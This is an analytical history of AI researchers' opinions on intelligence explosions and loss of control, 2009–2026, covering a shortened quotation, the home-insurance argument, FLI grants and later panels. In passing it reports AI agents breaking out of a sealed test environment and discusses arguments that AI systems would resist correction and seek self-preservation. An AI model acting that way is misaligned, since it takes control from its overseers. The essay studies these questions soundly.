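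Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and much of the work cited in the research agenda on self-modification, corrigibility and the foundations of decision-making came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2014 and 2015. In 2009 a sceptical AI researcher could reasonably have complained that writers on superintelligence offered philosophical arguments but few problems to work on. By 2015 that complaint was less justified, and a researcher could work on the problems without having become more worried about AI.

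### The shortened quotation

The section on control ends with superintelligence and the intelligence explosion. This part consists mostly of quotations from the 2009 interim report, which Horvitz co-wrote, and from a 2014 paper he wrote for Stanford's long-term study of AI.

In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* quotes this sentence only as far as "intelligence explosion". An ellipsis replaces the rest, and the quotation resumes at "Nevertheless", where the panel recommends research on verifying complex systems. It ends just before the advice to tell the public about the low likelihood of radical outcomes. The cut was already in the version of 23 January 2015, so it was not a magazine editor's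 attempt to save space.

A critic could say that the authors cut the most inconvenient words in the report. The passage appears in a section about keeping control of AI, where a reader would want to know that the panel had doubted the danger of losing it. The authors also introduce the quotation by presenting research on superintelligence as potentially valuable for "maintaining reliable control in the long term". The panel had not made that connection. Its interim report justified such research as a way to understand the phenomenon better. The authors then quote the passage from Horvitz's 2014 paper in which he asks how people might lose control to a superintelligence. A reader who knew only these extracts would think that the panel had doubted the intelligence explosion but had no particular opinion about control.

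The omission can be read more charitably. The paragraph is about superintelligence and rapid self-improvement, and the authors kept the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, which bears directly on that subject. They could have hidden that scepticism by starting the quotation at "Nevertheless". They also marked the omission and cited the original, which was freely available. Horvitz and Selman both gave feedback on the document and the cut remained, so they may have seen it and thought it fair.

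The charitable reading is the more plausible account of the authors' motives, but the critic is right about the effect. The missing words are the panel's only explicit judgement on large-scale loss of control, and omitting them makes the two documents look more similar than they are.

### The home-insurance argument

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made the case for research without trying to show that a disaster was likely. They wrote that estimates of when or whether AI would surpass people varied widely, but that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible. They cited two experts who had wrongly dismissed new technologies. Rutherford had called atomic energy "moonshine", and the British Astronomer Royal had called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik. They argued that a non-negligible chance justified a modest investment in research, just as the small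 chance of a fire justifies home insurance.

The research is worth its cost if p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of a disaster, r is the share of that chance that the research would remove, L is the loss the disaster would cause, and C is the cost of the research.

Suppose the research costs $10 million and would remove a thousandth of the risk, and that the disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat more than the world produced in 2015. These figures are illustrative, and someone who counts human extinction as a loss would put the cost of the disaster far higher.

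| Chance of disaster (p) | Expected benefit (p × r × L) | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $20 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | No |

Somebody who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand should support the research, as should somebody who puts it at one in five. A panellist who held the lower estimate throughout could have told the public in 2009 that radical outcomes were unlikely and still endorsed the agenda in 2015. The same endorsement could have come from a panellist whose estimate rose from one in a thousand to one in five over those years. On these figures, support for the agenda rules out only a forecast below one in 10,000.

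Opposition to the research is equally hard to interpret. If early research would remove only a millionth of the risk, $10 million would be well spent only if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%. Robin Hanson's view that people would understand the problem better later is largely a view about how much of the risk early research would remove, so he could reject early spending without thinking the danger small.

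Insurance is an imperfect comparison because an insurer pays after the house burns down, but nobody can compensate humanity for its own extinction. The research has to prevent the loss, so its value depends on r, and the authors gave no reason to think r was large enough. They also applied the argument to the chance that researchers would succeed in building very capable AI, which is different from the chance of a disaster. Someone might put the chance of success at 50% and the chance of disaster after success at one in 500. The overall chance of disaster would then be one in a thousand, which is enough to justify the research on the figures above, but the estimate of disaster after success needs its own argument.

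The formula is also open to a familiar objection. If L is large enough, it can justify spending money to prevent almost any imaginable catastrophe, however unlikely. The words "non-negligible" and "modest" are meant to prevent this, but the argument gives no probability below which a risk is negligible. The formula also compares the research only with doing nothing, and $10 million might do more good elsewhere. These problems are serious for a proposal to spend a large share of the world's resources on AI safety, but they matter much less for a programme costing a few million dollars, which was all that the Future of Life Institute could afford in 2015.

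### Musk's gift and the call for proposals

CSER, the Cambridge centre that had supported the conference, announced on 15 January 2015 that Elon Musk was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial (CSER 2015). The Future of Life Institute had published the open letter four days earlier. Most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes Musk as agreeing with the leading AI researchers who were "saying that AI safety is important".

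In its call, the institute offered about $6 million of the gift to research projects and to new centres for policy and forecasting. It issued the priorities document alongside the call as a guide. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications for a total of around $100 million. The institute invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May, and a review panel met in late June to choose the winners.

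By then Open Philanthropy had become a second donor. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how its staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded and added $1,186,000. The added money also let the institute use all of Musk's gift, which had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years. Without it, some of the gift would have gone unspent if any of the winning projects lasted only one or two years.

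Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced on 1 July that 37 teams would receive about $7 million over three years. Fortune (2015) described all of this as Musk's money, overlooking Open Philanthropy's share. The exact total is slightly uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6,704,830, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The institute does not explain the differences. By any of these figures, the winners received about 6 or 7% of what applicants had requested.

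### How the money was divided

The table divides the awards into near-term and long-term research, which the institute did not do. The division is based on the published project summaries, or on a project's title where the summary has little information about timing. Projects on teaching machines human values or overseeing machines have their own row because they use existing methods but address one of the document's long-term problems.

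| Kind of award | Awards | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety, ethics, law and economics | 19 | $3.19 million | 48% |
| Human values and oversight | 5 | $0.69 million | 10% |
| Human-level, superhuman or self-improving AI | 8 | $0.88 million | 13% |
| Bostrom's policy research centre | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Near-term research received about two thirds of the money for projects. The long-term share depends heavily on whether it includes Nick Bostrom's centre, a joint venture between Oxford and Cambridge that won by far the largest award. With the centre included, long-term research received 46% of the total. A few projects could go in another row. For example, Michael Webb's study of taxes in a fully automated economy is listed under near-term research because economics is in the short-term half of the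 priorities document.

The projects closely matched the document's theory. Percy Liang of Stanford proposed methods for detecting when a system's assumptions no longer hold, meaning that φ is false. Weld, who had written with Etzioni in 1994, wanted planning programs to recognise harmful side effects, which would help when ψ leaves something out. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $250,000, partly to improve toy models of corrigible agents.

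The reviewers also funded rival approaches to self-modifying machines. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to build simple agents that use partial solutions to the problem Gödel's theorem creates. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 for an approach that does not use proofs. He argued that proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world, and that a machine should instead make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supports. This is easier to put into practice, but a dangerous change might look harmless until the machine had become too capable to correct.

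Open Philanthropy described the programme's weaknesses. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. This may be one reason why deep learning, the source of much of later AI, was under-represented. Fuxin Li's project, one of the few on the subject, examined why image-recognition networks fail when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and how a network could estimate its own confidence. Some applicants also told Open Philanthropy they were concerned about the makeup of the review panel.

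The field was so small that its organisers and grant recipients overlapped. Dewey helped to run the competition after co-writing the document that guided it. Russell, the document's lead author, received the largest project grant, $342,727, and Francesca Rossi, who had served on the conference's scientific committee, received the second largest. Because of this overlap, the list of winners is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought worth studying. The choices were not necessarily unfair, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers.

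### The panellists who received grants

Five of the 25 panellists of 2009 won grants as lead investigators: Tom Dietterich, David Parkes, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman, with $200,000 each, and Bart Selman, with $24,950. Together they received about an eighth of the money. Two of the five, Veloso and Wellman, were not among the early signers of the open letter.

Four of the five proposed work that someone could support without expecting superintelligence:

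- Dietterich wanted systems to cope with "unknown unknowns", features of the world that their designers never thought of. His algorithms would detect that something unexpected had happened, make sure that an action was safe before trying to maximise anything, and ask a person for help.
- Parkes proposed to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape incentives, to get good results from large numbers of AI systems with different owners.
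- Veloso planned to make robots explain their decisions, a topic from the 2009 interim report that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had left off their list.
- Wellman would simulate financial markets to find out how trading programs might cause a crash.

All four projects would have fitted easily into the 2009 panel's recommendations. Researchers accepted money for them, but this is very weak evidence that their attitude to loss of control had changed, especially since academics regularly describe their existing interests in terms that suit a funder.

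*AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces Selman's project summary, which begins with a "general consensus" that progress is accelerating and that AI will reach human level within one or two decades. The technical abstract adds "on a range of cognitive tasks", which makes the claim much weaker. Even so, the claim is striking because Selman's 2009 report had called the field's progress somewhat disappointing. It also overstates the agreement among researchers, since the median expert in the surveys Bostrom presented in San Juan gave human-level AI only an even chance by 2040.

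Selman wanted to know whether AI would surpass people, and how quickly. He planned to use computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. If the problem takes n² steps, the faster computer can handle about 32 times as many parts. A machine that improved its own hardware might therefore get much better at some kinds of thinking and barely improve at others.

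This is a precise version of the doubt Selman had expressed to Popular Science in January, that problems can become harder faster than computers become more powerful. It is also very close to the research on intelligence explosions that "some panelists" had asked for in 2009. Six years later, one of the panel's chairs received a grant to begin that research, the second smallest of the 37 awarded.

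## What the 2009 panellists said and did afterwards

Selman's grant shows that he wanted to study the intelligence explosion, but not how likely he thought one was. The panellists' own statements are better evidence of what they expected. Only Horvitz, Selman and McAllester seem to have publicly given an opinion on the intelligence explosion or loss of control both in 2009 and around the time of the open letter. Five more (Dietterich, Mitchell, Etzioni, Ng and Boden) left usable statements from one of the two periods.

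### Horvitz and Dietterich in 2015

In January 2015, within weeks of signing the open letter, Horvitz recorded a video to mark a prize from AAAI. He mentioned the concern that people might one day lose control of some kinds of machine intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He also thought that AI systems could become conscious, so he was not calm because he expected little of AI.

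This forecast is much like the one Horvitz and Selman published in 2009, but this time Horvitz gave a reason, which was that he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems. If people will keep control by taking precautions, someone has to work out what those precautions are, so an optimist of this kind has good reason to sign a letter asking for research. Horvitz may have thought the same in 2009, but he and Selman did not give his reasons in the interim report.

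He and Dietterich set out their position more fully that October in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, urged their colleagues to concentrate on five near-term risks, in this order:

1. Bugs in AI software. It is hard to guarantee that a system that learns will behave properly, especially in situations nobody foresaw. One remedy is a second process that watches what the system does, compares it with what the designer intended, and intervenes or raises an alarm.
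2. Cyberattacks. An attacker could change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data or with the preferences built into it.
3. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a machine that obeys too literally. Their example was a car that drives at 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible.
4. Shared control between people and machines. Misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots had played a part in airline accidents.
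5. The effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

The 2009 interim report had covered bugs, attacks and shared control, but not jobs or machines that obey too literally. Russell had used nearly the same example of a car in San Juan to explain why a very capable machine could be dangerous. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted the connection, writing that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They thought machines should work out what people mean, ask when unsure, and "always be open for feedback".

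This is a sensible requirement, but they didn't explain how to meet it in a very capable system. If Omohundro was right that machines will tend to resist correction, the designers of such a system could not assume it would be open to feedback.

Dietterich and Horvitz were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. They wrote that it "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning, though they admitted that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work. Selman had made a similar argument to Popular Science in January. The argument is better than any in the interim report, but it does not show that machines must stop improving at around the human level, because people face the same limits when they learn and reason. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves allowed that machines might make "significant jumps" in competence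 by redesigning themselves.

They also warned that even an autonomous system that was not particularly intelligent could be especially dangerous if it were given access, without careful oversight, to large weapons, a major part of the world's financial markets, or devices that can make billions of biologically active molecules.

Dietterich and Horvitz concluded that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if they judge the risks "to be very small and far in the future". The "even if" leaves it slightly unclear whether this was their own estimate, but it fits what Horvitz had said in January. They asked for deeper study of superintelligence and of other ways people might lose control, even temporarily. If the studies found a significant risk, people would have to develop and adopt safety practices.

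In 2009 only some of the panellists wanted research on the intelligence explosion, and the interim report recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Dietterich and Horvitz later recommended the research outright and left out that reassurance. They asked for a "two-way channel" with the public and cited Good's 1965 article and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The interim report had not named Good or any other scholar who took the danger seriously.

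In their shorter January version, they had been more dismissive, writing that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more in the realm of science fiction. They dropped that remark by October. One reader complained on an internet forum that they were playing down the danger to humanity's survival. Others thought the complaint unfair, and the post is now titled *(misleading title removed)*. Dropping one sentence is weak evidence that they changed their minds, and Horvitz was not much more alarmed two years later. In an article on the Computing Community Consortium's blog (2017), he described fears of superintelligence and loss of control as "echoing themes from age-old stories". The interim report had also traced such fears to novels and films.

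Dietterich's own priorities in 2015 were among the more everyday risks. In a video made to accompany the October article *Rise of Concerns about AI*, he and Horvitz discussed whether jobs would disappear and whether a very small group would own the AI systems and keep the profits. Dietterich thought the big challenge was coping with "unknown unknowns", such as a patient with a disease new to a medical system, and he had just received a grant to work on that problem. No individual forecast by him from 2009 seems to survive. He helped present the panel's work to other researchers in July 2009, but he may have been reporting the panel's opinion rather than his own.

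### Mitchell and the fear about personal data

Mitchell is the only panellist who publicly described the Asilomar meeting as changing his thinking. He told The New York Times in July 2009 that it made him want to be "more outspoken about these issues", chiefly personal data. He may have meant more than privacy, but he did not name any other issues. He also did not say whether he still thought Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off.

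Horvitz had the same worry in January 2015, when he told the BBC that AI systems might invade people's privacy by "weaving together" the data they leave behind. He thought AI could also help to protect privacy, and imagined a service that would tell users there was a one in 10,000 chance of anybody ever looking at one of their queries.

By then Mitchell had signed the open letter and given his talk in San Juan, but neither shows what he thought about loss of control.

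### Ng, Etzioni and Boden

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known sceptical remark of the period. In a February 2015 interview, now on the website Jezebel as *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and people might be dying there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but added "I don't know".

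Ng claimed that the danger was very far away and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. The second claim was already doubtful in February 2015, because the priorities document, published the month before, listed problems that researchers were working on, such as how to build a system that accepts correction. The first was a forecast, and by his own account an extremely uncertain one.

Ng's comparison with Mars also assumes that people could wait until a problem became noticeable and then deal with it, which Good had disputed. Waiting could work for crowding on Mars because a population grows over generations, but an intelligence explosion might leave people no time to react. Anyone who rejects Good's argument will find the comparison apt, but it gives no reason to reject the argument.

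Ng repeated the line often. In a Quora answer (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*), he applied it to "evil superintelligence" and added that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet. He used it again at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, where he said he was more worried about robots taking people's jobs. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to people starting committees to study killer robots, but said "I don't want to be on it". Ng had already been on such a committee, since the 2009 panel had a subgroup on loss of control and he appears in its photograph at Asilomar.

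Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, wrote his attack on the popular fear of AI about a month before he signed the open letter. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a 9 December digest by his university department, quotes his main argument that people confuse intelligence with autonomy. He thought that expecting AI to pursue its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to make its own calculations. He noted that programs of the day could not pass a science test for nine- and ten-year-olds, and expected that much of what is easy for a child would remain extremely hard for software "for many years to come".

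Etzioni's signature on the letter was compatible with his criticism of fears about AI. He warned that if "unjustified fears lead us to constrain AI", people could lose advances that would save lives. The letter called for research on making AI do what people want and did not propose any constraints. Etzioni had advocated safe software agents since 1994.

Signing did not soften Etzioni's public statements. In autumn 2016, the year he ran his own survey of AI researchers, he told Scientific American in *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about handing the world over to machines. The summary of his October 2017 lecture on Stevens Institute of Technology's page *Dr. Oren Etzioni* (2017) includes advice to get beyond "hype and hysteria".

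Boden was as sceptical as Ng about the timing, but her 2015 lecture showed that she was more welcoming to people who worried. She gave the lecture for CSER, the Cambridge centre, which mentioned when it announced the letter that she was one of its advisers. None of the three seems to have left a personal forecast from 2009, so it is only an inference that they were already sceptical then.

### McAllester's continued belief in an intelligence explosion

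McAllester told Lance Fortnow in 2009 that the singularity would definitely happen, and he still expected it years later. In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander included him in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex list of prominent AI researchers who took the danger or the singularity seriously. Alexander quoted a Pittsburgh newspaper in which McAllester said machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves and called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

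McAllester was calmer on his own blog. He thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and recalled that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, used to say it was between five and five hundred years away. Given this uncertainty, he thought it prudent to consider how to make AI friendly. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe, which would give researchers a chance to test their methods before the machines became dangerous.

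This plan works only if the safe stage lasts long enough and methods that work for weak machines also work for strong ones. McAllester's own "AI chain reaction" is a reason to doubt both, because a machine that rapidly builds better versions of itself might soon leave the safe stage.

Fortnow did not record whether McAllester thought the singularity would be dangerous. McAllester may have become more worried between 2009 and 2015, or he may have been worried all along and found journalists more interested by 2015.

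### Sorting the panellists

The table shows each person's earlier statement beside a later one. The forecast in the last column is how likely they thought an intelligence explosion or large-scale loss of control was, not how soon they expected human-level AI.

| Panellist | Around 2009 | 2014–2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz | Horvitz and Selman, August 2009: overall scepticism, radical outcomes unlikely | BBC, January 2015: does not expect loss of control. *Rise of Concerns About AI*, October 2015: wants deeper study | Same forecast, more support for research |
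| Selman | Horvitz and Selman, August 2009: as above | Popular Science, January 2015: an AI takeover is not a big worry. Grant, July 2015: will study how far machines can improve | Same forecast, more support for research |
| McAllester | Fortnow's blog, 2009: the singularity will definitely happen | Slate Star Codex, May 2015: it is inevitable and dangerous | Unchanged |
| Mitchell | The New York Times, July 2009: had thought Joy and Kurzweil far off | San Juan talk, January 2015: a route to strong AI, with nothing about risk | Unknown |
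| Dietterich | No individual statement known | *Rise of Concerns About AI*, October 2015: doubts an intelligence explosion, wants deeper study | Unknown |
| Etzioni | No individual statement known | UW CSE, December 2014: intelligence is not autonomy | Unknown |
| Ng | No individual statement known | Jezebel, February 2015: like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Unknown |
| Boden | No individual statement known | Cambridge lecture, 2015: human-level AI may never arrive | Unknown |

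Nobody in the table is known to have changed their forecast. Two people kept the same forecast but gave more support to research, and one person's views did not change. It is unknown whether the other 22 changed their views. Seventeen of them are not in the table because they left only signatures, grants or accounts of what the panel as a whole thought, or nothing at all. For example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed Barbara Grosz as a notable signer of the July 2015 weapons letter, but the letter was about an arms race rather than machines escaping control.

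Of the panellists, Selman came closest to changing his forecast. In his grant summary, he expected much faster progress than he had in the interim report, but he still doubted that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

Where a panellist's statement from 2009 is missing, one could assume that they shared the panel's overall scepticism. This is riskier than it looks, because McAllester's opinion was the opposite. Under that assumption, Dietterich and Boden, who were sceptical in 2015 but welcomed attention to the subject, would join Horvitz and Selman as more supportive of research. Ng and Etzioni would join McAllester as unchanged, in Etzioni's case because he had wanted safe software agents since 1994. The count would be none changed, four more supportive of research, three unchanged and 18 unknown.

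Panellists may also have changed their minds without saying so publicly. Alexander quotes Russell as saying that senior people in the field who had never expressed concern were "privately thinking" they needed to take the issue very seriously. Russell was well placed to hear such views, but he was also campaigning on the issue and did not name anyone.

In 2015 Horvitz and Selman had little worry about the risks but supported some research, a common position at the time. Alexander argued that sceptics and their opponents both wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work, without any panic or bans. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summed this up as agreement that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Selman fits this description well, since he thought "a few people" should study superintelligence. Ng fits it less well, since he would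 tolerate the work but saw no point in it. As the arithmetic of the home-insurance argument shows, people can agree on a small research programme even when their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that was much stronger than the open letter. The center declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) gives the full text.

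At least six of the 2009 panellists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023: Horvitz, Selman, McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Michael Wellman and Alan Mackworth. Only three of them (Horvitz, Selman and Mackworth) were among the eight panellists who had signed the 2015 open letter early. The other five early signers (Dietterich, Etzioni, Mitchell, Parkes and Boden) are not among the names displayed in 2023, and neither is Ng. They may have refused, never heard from the organisers, or signed further down the list.

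Etzioni, a sceptic, was on the early list of signatories in 2015, and McAllester was not. In 2023 McAllester was on the list and Etzioni was not, as one would expect with a text that mentions extinction. The Center also wanted signatures to mean more. It said the statement was partly meant to show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

In January 2015 neither Horvitz nor Selman had seemed much worried about losing control of AI, but eight years later both signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Their forecasts may have changed less than their public message, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can call it both unlikely and a global priority. The statement also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a signer could have been thinking of terrorists using AI to design a disease. Even so, it is hard to imagine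 either of them signing it in 2009.

The larger shift came after 2015, at least among the panellists whose opinions can be followed. For Horvitz it probably came after July 2017, when he was still comparing the fear of lost control to age-old stories. The evidence for a shift comes mainly from Horvitz and Selman. McAllester's signature is consistent with what he was already saying by 2015, and there are no earlier forecasts by McIlraith, Wellman or Mackworth to compare with their signatures. The 2023 signatures also don't establish what Horvitz, Selman and McAllester think at the end of 2026, after three more years of very rapid progress, and the absence of Dietterich's and Ng's names is even weaker evidence of what they think.

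Etzioni has continued to argue in public. In *Etzioni on AI*, a column published on 11 October, Etzioni (2026) described a New York Post video in which he debated Max Tegmark, a co-author of the priorities document. They disagreed about whether the AI had gone rogue or people had made a mistake when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a sealed test environment that summer. Etzioni, who called Tegmark a "doomer" in his headline, presumably blamed the people, which would be consistent with his old argument that intelligence is not autonomy. Both explanations can be true, since a badly built enclosure can let agents do something nobody asked for.

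The two men agreed that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need. The second point was not new among the panellists, since Dietterich and Horvitz had warned in 2015 about autonomous systems with access to dangerous resources. But Etzioni, who in 2014 had mainly feared that people would constrain AI without good reason, was recommending a constraint by 2026.

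## Later panels and surveys of AI researchers

The 2009 panellists whose opinions are known are too few to represent AI research as a whole, and the Future of Life Institute chose whom to invite to Puerto Rico. Later expert panels and surveys are better evidence about the wider field because the institute did not choose their participants.

### Horvitz's plan for a hundred-year study

Horvitz was planning a successor to the 2009 panel well before the Puerto Rico conference. Early in 2014 he proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year study of AI and its effects on people, and Stanford accepted that June. A standing committee would recruit a new panel of experts every five years. In his founding memo, Horvitz traced the idea to the 2009 panel. He thought many of that panel's questions would be hard to address in a single setting.

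Horvitz listed 18 topics for the study, from privacy to the philosophy of mind, and gave loss of control its own entry. He asked whether people could lose control to a superintelligence, how that might happen, and what research would help them understand the danger of an intelligence explosion. He noted that scientists as well as science-fiction writers had raised the possibility. In the 2009 interim report, he and Selman had attributed such concerns to lay people.

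Horvitz had already asked for research on the subject in 2014, so the open letter cannot have persuaded him that it deserved study. He was not alarmed, though. He expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced. He also wanted the study to examine whether anxiety about losing control might slow or stop valuable research. He thought research on the danger could calm people, either by showing that the outcomes they feared were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely.

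### The Stanford report of 2016

Peter Stone, a 2009 panellist from the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first Stanford panel. Four of its other 16 members had also sat on the 2009 panel: Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe. The seven-member standing committee, which chose the panel's subject, included four more 2009 panellists: Barbara Grosz (its chair), Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell. In total, nine of the 24 people on the two bodies were 2009 panellists. Five of the nine are among the six panellists missing from the Asilomar group photograph, so they had probably not been at the meeting on which the Stanford study was modelled.

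Stone's panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016) in September 2016, 20 months after the open letter. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. It also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

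This is at least as dismissive as the 2009 interim report, and in one respect more so, since Horvitz and Selman had called radical outcomes unlikely rather than impossible. But a race of superhuman robots is an image from films, and someone could think it absurd and still worry about Good's ultraintelligent machine, which needs no body. The word "imminent" also limits the finding to the near future, and the panel looked only as far as 2030.

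At least three members of Stone's panel had signed the open letter: Etzioni, Parkes and the law professor Ryan Calo. Their example suggests that people who signed it in January 2015 were not necessarily alarmed about AI.

The panel also warned that a society that approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion might slow its development or drive it underground, which would impede work on making it safe. Horvitz had raised a similar worry in his memo, and so had Etzioni before he signed the open letter.

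The panel probably based its finding about an imminent threat more on general judgement than on a special investigation. The standing committee had asked it to consider life in a typical North American city, which the panel divided into eight areas, such as transport, healthcare and education. Loss of control was not one of these areas, and the panel treated military uses as outside its scope.

Stone's panel opened its overview by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional. Ten years later, the 12-person Stanford panel that wrote the study's third report, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, took a different view. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions, including that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

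The contrast does not show that anyone on Stone's panel changed their mind. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) names four members of the new panel (Wooldridge, Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker), and none of them served on Stone's panel or the 2009 panel. The technology had also changed. Stone's panel saw no sign of a general-purpose AI in 2016, whereas Wooldridge told reporters that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. A careful sceptic in 2016 might therefore have reached much the same conclusions as the new panel by 2026.

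### AAAI's 2025 panel

AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2024, with members who had taken part in both earlier meetings. Francesca Rossi, who had served on the Puerto Rico conference's scientific committee, led it as AAAI's president. Seven of the 24 researchers she chose had been on the 2009 panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. Stuart Russell was also on the 2024 panel. The panel worked mostly online from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and met in person for one day in January.

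AAAI (2025) published the result that March as *Future of AI Research*. One of its 17 chapters covered ethics and safety, and another covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual task. In December, Rossi moderated a discussion of AGI among Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at Aachen, in a video for AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

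Russell led the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. They quoted Turing's expectation that machines would take control and repeated Russell's argument from San Juan about badly specified objectives. They described self-preservation and resource gathering as "logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective".

This is a stronger form of Omohundro's 2008 argument, and probably too strong. Omohundro described tendencies that designers could counteract, and a system whose only goal is to finish a small task within a minute has little reason to gather resources. Conitzer and Russell also wrote that the field lacked the technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's ethical and safety risks. One of their open research questions was what early warning signs might show that AI systems were escaping human control.

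Conitzer and Russell attributed the field's earlier silence to several AI "winters", periods when researchers had promised too much and lost credibility. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, so philosophers such as Bostrom did the speculating. By 2025, some of that speculation had become ordinary engineering. Their example was guiding an AI system by telling it in English to choose the answer that sounds most like a wise and peaceful person such as Gandhi. They thought most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier.

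The 2009 and 2025 texts had different kinds of author, so the contrast between them does not by itself show that AAAI reversed its position. In 2009 McAllester, who expected an intelligence explosion, led the subgroup on control, but the two chairs, who did not expect one, wrote the published summary. In 2025 Russell, who had campaigned on the issue for a decade, helped to write the chapter. All seven returning panellists put their names to the whole report, which at least shows that they were willing to appear alongside his argument.

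The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community and received 475 responses. About a fifth came from students, two thirds came from people who worked mainly in universities, and just over half came from North America. AAAI gave no response rate. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, for example. Most of the published percentages on ethics and safety correspond exactly to whole numbers of people out of 160, so probably about 160 people answered that part, and they may well have been people who already cared about the subject.

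When asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% of respondents chose misinformation, 59% privacy and 49% responsibility. The leading concerns that AAAI reported did not include loss of control. Fifty-six percent thought that researchers working on short-term ethical problems and those working on long-term risks should coordinate better.

The answers about AGI attracted more attention. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods with more data and computing power would produce AGI. This opinion about one method implies little about how soon AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. A researcher could think scaling alone will fail and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within a few years.

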